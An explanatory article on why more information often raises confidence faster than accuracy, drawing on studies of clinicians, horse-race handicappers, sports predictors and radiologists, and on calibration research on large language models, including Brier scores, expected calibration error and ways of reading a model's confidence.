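# When more information raises confidence but not accuracy, in people and in AI models

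## What does it mean for confidence to exceed accuracy?

People who get more information about a case often become surer of their judgments without becoming more accurate. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when they read more text, reason for longer or go through further training. People who check the models' answers can show this gap too.

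Psychologists have known for decades that confidence can grow faster than accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which clinicians judged one patient in several stages, with more facts about the patient at each stage. They grew much more confident with each stage, while their accuracy improved only modestly. More information can also mean the same fact repeated, a longer chain of reasoning, more training or a fuller explanation, and there is no reason to assume that all of these have the same effect.

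### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to its answer being right. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls short.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and got 79% right, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points. But on science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did well, nearly all of them were underconfident. When asked for a person's age at death to within one year, they claimed a 34% chance of success when the true chance was about 10%. Psychologists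 call this pattern the hard-easy effect and described it in people in the 1970s. It means overconfidence can grow simply because the questions got harder.

A judge is calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy at every level of confidence, so that answers they give with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A judge can have zero overconfidence on average and still be poorly calibrated, because being too sure on half the questions can cancel out being too hesitant on the other half.

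Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

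A judge can have calibration without discrimination. Suppose Anna answers ten questions, gets seven right and says "70%" every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify her three mistakes. Ben also gets seven right, but he says "90%" on those seven and "60%" on the three he gets wrong. His average confidence is 81%, so he is overconfident by 11 points. Rechecking only his less confident answers would catch every error, but someone who took his numbers at face value would bet on those three answers too.

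### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found researchers using "overconfidence" to mean three things: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. A student who believes she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

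Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others; on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and think they did better. Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. Before a quiz a student expects a score of m, and afterwards she has a rough impression, y, of how it went. Her best estimate lies between the two:

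expected score = α × m + (1 − α) × y

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression becomes less reliable. If she expected a score of 5, has an impression of 3 and weights the two equally, she will guess 4. If 3 is her true score, she has overestimated it, though her reasoning was sound. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, and she concludes that they scored higher than she did.

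Most studies of overestimation ask people how sure they are of each answer and compare their confidence with their accuracy. Michael and colleagues test models the same way. Moore and Healy object that this design cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure that she answered a question correctly overrates both her performance and the precision of her knowledge. These studies don't measure overplacement, since participants don't compare themselves with anyone else.

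### Scoring stated probabilities

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. The score that Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. In the form now common for right-or-wrong answers it reads:

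Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

If seven of ten answers are right and the confidence in each is 90%, every right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and every wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, and the overconfidence is 20 points. With 70% confidence in each of the same ten answers, as Anna had, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, and the overconfidence is zero.

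Brier's paper contains almost the same example, with ten forecasts and rain on three occasions. His original formula counts the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are double those in the form above. A constant forecast of 70% dry scores 0.42 on his scale, instead of 0.21. The ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, less than half as much, because the forecaster had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones.

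Why does the honest report win? Suppose that a judge believes an answer has probability q of being right, and reports p. By her own lights her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when she reports what she believes. If q is 0.7 and she reports 0.9, her expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.21, an increase of 0.2² = 0.04. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper when no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper when every other report has a worse one.

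Many sensible-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y instead of its square, the average penalty in the ten-answer example would be 0.42 for reporting 70%, 0.34 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A judge who believed 70% would therefore do best to report 100%. However, propriety concerns only reporting, so someone who sincerely but wrongly believes 90% will still report 90%.

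Much of the research on language models uses a different measure, expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is their accuracy and confₘ is their average confidence. ECE has no sign, so it cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that its value also depends on the choice of bins.

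A more serious weakness is that ECE doesn't measure discrimination. Anna's ECE is 0. Ben's is 0.25 (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6), worse than the 0.20 of somebody who says "90%" to everything. But Ben's Brier score is 0.115, far better than Anna's 0.21. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that even a classifier that gives every input the same base-rate probabilities can reach an ECE of zero.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In a decomposition from weather forecasting, it equals calibration error minus discrimination (which forecasters call resolution) plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. For Anna, the three terms are 0, 0 and 0.21.

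### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers measure people's confidence by asking them how confident they are. They can ask a language model too, or they can calculate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token-based confidence is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Because this product shrinks as an answer gets longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Many companies do not give outsiders these probabilities.

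Stated confidence needs no such access, because the researcher asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measure how often the model gives the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this agreement measure as the vote share of the most common answer. Researchers usually group answers by meaning rather than exact wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

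Earlier studies disagree about which measure of confidence is best, partly because each measure depends on things other than the model's chance of being right. Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the question, the answer and its grade fixed and changed only that preceding text. Average token-based confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, the change also reversed whether token-based or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

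Stated confidence reflects more than those token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in the confidence stated by Google's Gemma 3 27B, while the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. Altering that activity changed the stated confidence, but altering the activity at the point where the answer begins did not. They conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

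That evaluation may still change depending on how someone asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering made sense for any model more than two-thirds sure. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated confidence of 90% or more. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

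A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its answers measures consistency rather than accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, on a graduate-level science test. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent (89% agreement on average, against 82%), but its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. A memorised shortcut or a misconception can produce the same wrong answer in every sample.

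Agreement can still be the more informative signal. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every measure, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and after calibration, stated confidence mostly stayed close to that figure, which is roughly Anna's strategy.

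Training can change any of these readings. Fine-tuning trains a model further after its initial training on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Some versions of RLVR add a Brier score to the reward.

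### Three outcomes that look alike

Confidence can come to exceed accuracy in quite different ways. Suppose a judge answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets seven right, then receives more information and answers again.

| | Right answers | Confidence in each | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| Accuracy flat, confidence up | 7 of 10 | 90% | 20 points | 0.25 |
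| Accuracy up, confidence up more | 8 of 10 | 95% | 15 points | 0.18 |
| Accuracy down, confidence up | 6 of 10 | 80% | 20 points | 0.28 |

When accuracy rises more slowly than confidence, the judge becomes overconfident but gets more answers right and has a better Brier score, so it would be a mistake to withhold the material from her. When accuracy stays flat, the material only makes her probabilities worse. When accuracy falls, it also makes her answers worse, though her overconfidence is the same 20 points.

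In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B with RLVR, and its accuracy rose more slowly than its confidence. The model became better at mathematics, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Hong and colleagues found the other two patterns in the same 86 students, who diagnosed imaginary patients. Some had first studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes. In the first experiment, these students were 9 points less accurate and 16 points more overconfident than those who hadn't. Lower accuracy accounts for 9 of those 16 points, so higher confidence accounts for only about 7. In the second experiment, where students could decline to see further symptoms, accuracy did not differ detectably between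 the groups, but those who had studied the sheet were still 12 points more overconfident.

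## What happened when experts were given more information?

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) reports an experiment in which 32 judges read the same file about one person: 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, describes the file as the life of "a relatively normal individual" in four chronological sections. After each section, the judges answered the same 25 questions about the person and stated their confidence. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right on average.

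| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Between the first stage and the last, confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than 2, or about half a question out of 25. By the end, the judges' confidence implied 13 right answers, but they had 7. They also changed fewer answers at each stage, even though more than 70% of their answers were still wrong.

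The hard-easy effect cannot explain why the gap grew, because the questions stayed the same. But somebody who has already given the same answer three times may be surer of it for that reason alone, and Oskamp's design doesn't separate that effect from the effect of reading more.

A bigger worry is that the judges, even at their best, got only about two more answers right than they would have by guessing. Perhaps the file contained little relevant to the questions. If so, no reader could have improved much, and the flat accuracy is weak evidence about files that do contain the answers, although the judges were wrong to become more confident either way. Oskamp also used only one case. If this person was unusual in some respect, all 32 judges could have made the same mistakes, and recruiting more judges would not have helped.

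### Forty races with disguised horses

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, tested experts on 40 cases instead of one. The experts were handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' past records. Slovic thought handicapping resembled investment analysis, since both require combining large amounts of numerical information. He described the study while it was still under way in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk at the Institute for Quantitative Research in Finance that was mainly about why people fail to follow their own policies.

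Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry, how often its jockey had won and how recently it had raced. Each chose the 5 he would most want, then the top 10, 20 and 40. According to the CIA chapter, Slovic then gave them real data on 40 past races, disguised so that nobody could identify the horses. The handicappers predicted the top five finishers in each race four times, once with each amount of information, stating their confidence each time.

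Collins's *Additional information* gives figures for three of the four levels. The handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time whether they had 5, 10 or 40 variables. There were ten horses in each race, so a random pick would have won 10% of the time. Their confidence rose from 19% with 5 variables to 24% with 10 and over 30% with 40. They started out almost perfectly calibrated and ended up overconfident by more than 13 points.

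On average, accuracy again stayed flat while confidence rose, but the handicappers' individual results differed. The blogger Big Al (2020), in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, quotes Slovic's own warning that the flat curve was "somewhat misleading". With more information, all eight handicappers became more confident, but three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. Some of this variation may be luck. An accuracy of 17% is about 7 winners in 40 races, so one or two lucky picks, each worth 2.5 percentage points, could move a handicapper from one group to another.

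Slovic was more interested in consistency. He had the handicappers judge races a second time and compared their two rankings in three ways: how often the first choice changed, how many of the five places changed, and how far the horses moved in total. By all three measures, the handicappers were less consistent when they had more information. This gave them more reason to doubt their rankings, yet they became more confident. The extra variables may have contained something useful, but the growing inconsistency may have cancelled out the benefit.

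The handicappers chose the variables themselves, so the first five were the ones they considered most valuable. Many later ones probably overlapped with these, as a horse's wins overlap with its earnings, so it is not very surprising that accuracy stayed flat. The study therefore does not show that additional information never helps experts. It was also small, and the CIA chapter cites it as an unpublished manuscript.

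### Football statistics and basketball team names

Thirty-five years later, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) reported three more studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. The psychologist Markman describes one of them in a Health Care Blog post, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). The researchers asked experts in college football to predict the results of games from information about the teams' performance, without telling them which schools were playing.

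In all three studies, confidence rose more than accuracy. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use extra information. Markman makes the stronger claim that confidence rises even when accuracy does not. The summary by Tsai and colleagues doesn't show whether accuracy stayed flat or rose slowly, but it gives no indication that more information made the predictions worse.

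In *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007), more information made people worse at predicting basketball games. Participants predicted the results of professional games from performance statistics, and half also saw the teams' names. Those who saw the names were more confident and less accurate. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money than fans who did not, but they still believed that the knowledge had improved their predictions. Because money was at stake, this suggests that the pattern was more than carelessness in filling in a confidence scale.

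A team's name can remind a fan of star players, old rivalries and last week's game. Those memories may have distracted the fans from the statistics. Slovic disguised his horses and Tsai and colleagues withheld the schools' names, so neither experiment could have detected this effect. Outside the laboratory, experts usually know the names. This will help some of them, because they know about an injury or a new coach that the statistics don't yet reflect. Others may be distracted and do worse than these two experiments suggest.

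### Learning from solved examples

In all of these studies, the extra information was about the case that people had to judge. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) instead gave people solved examples of the same kind of problem. They predicted that the examples would make people more confident but not more accurate. This was a reasonable prediction, because an answer tends to look obvious once people know it, and when each example has many features, it is easy to find a rule that fits ten examples but fails on the next one.

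In the first of Fischhoff and Slovic's eight experiments, 52 people spent five minutes studying ten samples of handwriting. Five of the writers were American and five were European, and all had written the same Latin sentence. Labels showed each writer's continent to 22 participants, while the other 30 saw no labels. Everyone then classified ten new samples and stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had chosen samples that other students classified little better than chance, and they believed nobody could learn the task in five minutes.

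They were wrong, and they were wrong again in the second experiment, where people learned to classify artificial cases of stomach ulcers as malignant or benign from seven signs. Here are the results of the first six experiments:

| Task | Accuracy without labels | Confidence without labels | Accuracy with labels | Confidence with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% | 64.5% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
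| Ulcers | 58.5% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 70.2% |
| Stocks | 44.0% | 67.1% | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Horse races | 39.1% | 65.1% | 41.5% | 60.3% |
| Children's drawings | 52.3% | 67.7% | 54.1% | 66.7% |
| Children's drawings, with a warning | 45.6% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 63.1% |

In the handwriting experiment, the labels raised accuracy by 24 points and confidence by only 10. People without labels were overconfident by 11 points, while people with labels were slightly underconfident. The ulcer experiment had a similar result, to the authors' "surprise (and chagrin)". In both experiments, the information raised accuracy and confidence, but accuracy rose more.

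The next three tasks were much harder to learn. Participants had to predict from a price chart whether a stock would rise or fall over the following month, pick the winner among three horses from 26 facts about each, or decide whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia. The labels made little difference to accuracy and did not raise confidence. Without them, people were already overconfident by 15 to 26 points. In the sixth experiment, Fischhoff and Slovic warned participants that nobody might be able to tell the drawings apart, and invited them to answer "50%" every time if they felt totally uncertain. Only 6 of the 76 participants did so, and average confidence fell by only about 5 points.

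In the seventh experiment, Fischhoff and Slovic used random numbers to make up voting records for a set of electoral precincts, so there was no real pattern to learn. They then asked people to predict the next election from a poll of the same precincts. Some participants also saw who had won each of the past elections, but this did not make them consistently more confident. Even odds would have been right, but the median odds people gave on their own predictions ranged from 2 to 1 up to 5 to 1 across versions of the task, whether or not they had seen the past winners.

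The last experiment varied the number of examples. With handwriting, people who studied no samples were 57% accurate and 64% confident. Those who studied two labelled samples were 63% accurate and 71% confident. People who had studied ten in the first experiment were 77% accurate and 75% confident. Overconfidence was therefore almost unchanged after two samples but gone after ten. With horse races, confidence stayed between 60% and 62% and accuracy at around 41%, whether people had studied zero, two or ten past races with the winners marked.

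Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that people who merely understand what a task requires tend to assume they have some ability to do it. Almost anyone can think up a rule, such as judging a medical term by whether it sounds malignant, and having a rule seems to be enough to make people believe it works. This can explain why people are overconfident before they receive any examples, but not why Slovic's handicappers, who weren't overconfident with five variables, became so as they received more.

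One reason for the difference may be that the handicappers received more cues, or items of information to use in a judgment, while the handwriting students received evidence about which cues to trust. Similarly, according to the CIA chapter, an intelligence analyst's accuracy depends on knowing which variables matter, how they are related and what their true values are. Most of the material that reaches an analyst adds detail on things the analyst has already considered, or covers variables that make little difference. Such material hardly affects accuracy, but it raises confidence because so much of it seems to support the analyst's conclusion.

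This account fits the handicappers and the handwriting students well, and it would also explain why labels didn't help in the stock task if the charts contained no reliable pattern to learn. But it is the chapter's interpretation of the earlier experiments, none of which compared the two kinds of information directly.

### Half-time scores

By the CIA chapter's reasoning, a half-time score should be useful, because the team that is ahead has an obvious advantage. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011) gave half-time scores to Turkish students who were predicting the results of English football matches. The students knew very little about English football, and in 82% of cases they were completely unfamiliar with one or both teams. When they recognised only one team, they picked it 95% of the time. This simple rule worked well,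 and their median accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 65.6% for British students who followed football.

The Turkish students first predicted all 32 matches in a round of the FA Cup, the main English knockout competition. They then predicted 19 of the matches again with the half-time scores, which are a useful cue. Their median accuracy was 60.0%, not significantly different from before, but their median confidence rose from 67.2% to 69.5% and their median overconfidence doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points.

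But the scores had little chance to help. Ayton and colleagues examined 388 predictions in which a student had recognised only one of the teams. The half-time score was level in 229 of them and the recognised team was ahead in another 117, so in nearly nine cases out of ten the score gave students no clear reason to change their minds. The other team was ahead in the remaining 42, and students switched to it in 17 of these. The two accuracy figures are also not fully comparable, because the first covers all 32 matches and the second only the 19 with half-time scores.

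Students who stuck with the team they recognised became more confident if it was ahead at half-time and less confident if it was behind. Contradictory information can also make analysts less confident, according to the CIA chapter. The students' average confidence may have risen simply because the scores supported their first choices much more often than they contradicted them. If so, people can adjust their confidence in the right direction after each new fact and still become too confident, by treating agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

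In a second experiment, 17 students in London predicted 44 foreign cup matches and could click a box to see the half-time score. This time the information seems to have helped. When students recognised only one of the teams, they were right 77.6% of the time if they had looked at the score and about 62% of the time if they hadn't (the second figure is calculated from the published totals). The students chose when to look, so the two groups of matches may have differed in other ways. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether confidence rose by more or less than the improvement justified.

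Ayton and colleagues measured confidence in two ways in their first experiment. The British students' median confidence was 70.1% when they rated each prediction separately. Afterwards, they estimated how many of their 32 predictions were right, and the median estimate was 56.3%. They were right 65.6% of the time, so they looked overconfident by the first measure and underconfident by the second. Both measures rose for the Turkish students after they saw the half-time scores. Their estimated share of right predictions went from 62.5%, which matched their accuracy exactly, to 68.8%.

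### More information for the same person, or a better-informed person?

Oskamp and Slovic found that the same people grew more confident as they received more material, and so did Ayton and colleagues in their first experiment. Comparisons between people who know different amounts have had more mixed results. The British football fans knew far more than the Turkish students, but they were only about 3 points more confident and 3 points more accurate, so the two groups were almost equally overconfident. In Fischhoff and Slovic's horse-racing task, people who had studied ten past races were no more confident than people who had studied none.

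beSpacific's *The illusion of information adequacy* summarises a larger comparison of this sort, with 1,261 participants. Researchers described a hypothetical situation and asked people to make a decision about it. Some participants received all the relevant information, while others received about half. Those with half assumed that they had enough, and felt just as competent to decide as those with everything. Which half they received had a strong influence on what they decided. They also expected most other people to decide the same way.

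People who don't know what they are missing have no reason to feel less sure, which may be why differences in confidence between groups are often small. Somebody who receives a file in four sections can see that they have more than before, and may feel that their confidence should rise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hall and colleagues found a difference in confidence between people who saw team names and people who did not. Hong and colleagues also found a difference between groups, with students becoming more overconfident after studying a sheet of symptoms.

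It is also unclear how much of the rise in confidence in Oskamp's and Slovic's studies came from the added information and how much from judging the same case four times. A control group that judged each case four times without receiving new information would help separate the two. If that group's confidence also rose, repetition would explain part of the effect, whereas if it stayed level, the evidence that the extra information caused the rise would be much stronger.

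## Does the same happen in medical diagnosis?

Oskamp's judges had to infer facts about a person from a file that may not have contained those facts. Doctors often have better evidence, because a scan or a blood test can show which disease a patient has. Extra information should therefore improve doctors' accuracy more often than it improved the judges', but doctors' confidence can still rise more or less than their accuracy does.

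*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2026) reviews 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students made diagnoses and stated their confidence. Most used vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. Only 33 analysed calibration, ten varied the information participants received or could seek, and five recorded confidence before the final diagnosis. Good calibration was rare. Some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence. Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, so counting the studies would not show which error is more common.

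The studies that varied the information had mixed results. In one, extra details about the patient that had no diagnostic value made participants more confident. In another, clinicians who received all the available information were more confident than those who had to gather it themselves. Access to a patient's electronic health record made clinicians more confident and more accurate. But a misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians towards wrong diagnoses, while their confidence stayed fairly high.

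Aiyer and colleagues propose that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. This would explain the mixed results, because the additional information could be good or bad. Only ten studies varied the information, so their proposal is closer to a hypothesis than an established finding.

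### Five minutes with a sheet of symptoms

Hong, Son and Kim tried to separate information about a patient from knowledge of diseases. In each of their two experiments, the 86 students diagnosed six imaginary patients, whose symptoms appeared in three stages. After each stage, the students chose one of four diseases and stated their confidence, from 25% (a guess) to 100%. Three physicians had checked the cases, and the researchers kept only those that people in a pilot study had diagnosed correctly 40% to 60% of the time.

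Thirty students received no sheet of diseases and symptoms, 27 studied one for five minutes beforehand, and 29 kept one throughout. Hong and colleagues report these levels of overconfidence, in percentage points:

| Group | Experiment 1, stages 1 / 2 / 3 | Experiment 2, stages 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 12 / 14 / 23 | 16 / 22 / 18 |
| Sheet for five minutes | 26 / 36 / 37 | 28 / 32 / 33 |
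| Sheet throughout | 6 / 8 / 3 | 12 / 13 / 12 |

The students who studied the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident at every stage, but they were less accurate than the others only in the first experiment.

The effect of the stages is much less clear. In the first experiment, average overconfidence across all the students rose from 15 to 19 to 21 points, but the rise was not statistically significant, and overconfidence did not rise among students who kept the sheet. Accuracy didn't change detectably from stage to stage either, even though the researchers had chosen the later symptoms to make the diseases easier to tell apart. The study therefore doesn't cleanly replicate Oskamp's result, although the average rise resembles a weaker version of it. With only six patients per student, the study may have been too small to detect a modest rise.

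The students who kept the sheet could consult it while diagnosing, whereas the five-minute group had to rely on memory, so comparing them doesn't show that a little knowledge is dangerous and more is safe. The paper is also inconsistent about whether both groups had the same sheet or those who kept it had a more detailed one. In the first experiment, students who kept the sheet were about as accurate as those who never had one, but less confident, perhaps because looking at it reminded them how many diseases can cause a cough. A better test of the effect of knowledge would be to give one group much longer to study the sheet before taking it away.

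The second experiment doesn't independently confirm the first, because the same students did both in one session and stayed in the same groups. Hong and colleagues also registered their hypotheses only after they had collected the data and done the main analyses, so readers can't check which predictions the researchers made in advance.

### Stopping the search too early

In the second experiment, the students could ask for more symptoms or stop. After the first stage, students without a sheet and those who kept one throughout both asked for more 60% of the time, compared with 42% for the five-minute group. At the next decision, the rates were 45% without a sheet, 61% with a sheet throughout and 33% in the five-minute group.

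Hong and colleagues conclude that overconfidence made students stop too soon. Doctors call this premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. The group differences fit this explanation, but they don't show that the most overconfident students within each group were the ones who stopped too soon. The sheet might also have reduced requests in another way, such as by making students feel they had already done their research.

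Stopping early didn't make the five-minute group detectably less accurate than the others in this experiment, which is unsurprising because the extra symptoms hadn't improved anyone's accuracy in the first experiment. Stopping early could do much more harm in a hospital, where the next test might reveal a tumour.

Practising doctors can also stop gathering information early. Meyer and Singh (2016), in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, discuss an experiment in which general practitioners questioned simulated patients who might have lung cancer. The doctors often failed to ask about important symptoms that the patients had but did not volunteer. When they found these symptoms, they were more likely to order investigations. The doctors had no time limit, so a lack of time can't explain the missing questions. Meyer and Singh suspect that overconfidence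 was partly responsible, though the experiment did not show this.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment they published with three colleagues in 2013. They gave 118 American internists two easier and two harder case vignettes, each in four phases: the patient's history, a physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, at 6.4 out of 10 compared with 7.2.

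More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests. The physicians did ask for more reference material on harder cases, which suggests that they had some sense of the difficulty. But as new results arrived, they tended to remain overconfident and keep their original diagnoses. This is evidence that extra information failed to correct their overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the information caused or increased it.

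Hard cases may also be harder to learn from. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) found that feedback improved medical interns' calibration on easy cases but not on difficult ones (*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*).

Simply making doctors less confident would not solve the problem. Aiyer and colleagues describe a study in which less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests, some of which may have been unnecessary. In another study, pathologists whose confidence better matched their accuracy were more likely to request further tests when they were unsure. A doctor who is unsure mainly when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong can order extra tests for those patients and spare the others.

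### Can doctors tell which of their diagnoses are wrong?

Confidence can help clinicians decide when to stop gathering information only if it tends to be higher when they are right. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians who made mental health or psychological judgments, such as whether a patient would become violent. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the clinicians' confidence was only slightly informative about their accuracy.

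Miller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians' confidence is better calibrated than researchers had assumed. They also found signs that small studies with weak or negative correlations were more likely to be published, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But a correlation, like AUROC, can't show whether clinicians are overconfident. The correlation was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as they do in experiments that reveal a case in stages.

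Physicians did better in a more recent experiment on headaches. In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) gave 52 physicians in France 60 vignettes and asked whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half of the vignettes contained at least one recognised warning sign, such as a sudden onset or a stiff neck. The physicians were overconfident, though less so than earlier studies had suggested, and their confidence was a reasonably good guide to which of their decisions were right.

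Lakhlifi and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used fewer than ten cases, which may not have resembled the ones doctors usually see. In the 2013 experiment with internists, for example, half of the vignettes were so hard that almost everyone got them wrong. With an easier selection, the same physicians would have looked much less overconfident. The experiment is good evidence that their confidence barely responded to difficulty, but it doesn't show how overconfident they usually are.

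Even so, doctors' confidence may not separate right from wrong diagnoses as well in other medical problems as it does with headaches. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both in the 60 cases they solved and in the 51 they got wrong. They spent longer on the cases they solved but did not look at detectably more test results. Doctors may find it easier to notice when they are unsure about a headache because they are choosing between two options, urgent or not, and have published warning signs to look for.

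### Telling the radiologist where it hurts

Seven of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians became more confident after receiving specialised images, such as MRI or CT scans. The added confidence would be justified if the images also made their diagnoses more accurate, but many studies of real patients can't test this because they have no independently established diagnosis to compare with the clinicians' own.

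The evidence from radiology is better because researchers can show radiologists the same images with and without information about the patient. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and found that such information usually improved the reports. In one of the studies, seven readers of X-rays of injured limbs were right 72.3% of the time when they knew only the general area of the injury, and 80.3% when they knew exactly where the symptoms were.

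Only three of the 20 studies measured confidence. The most useful one involved 226 foot X-rays, some with subtle fractures. When readers saw a picture marking where the patient felt pain, their accuracy rose from 79% to 82% and their confidence from 8.1 to 8.4 out of 10. If we treat the confidence scale as a percentage, both rose by three points. So more information doesn't have to make overconfidence worse, at least when it shows readers where to look.

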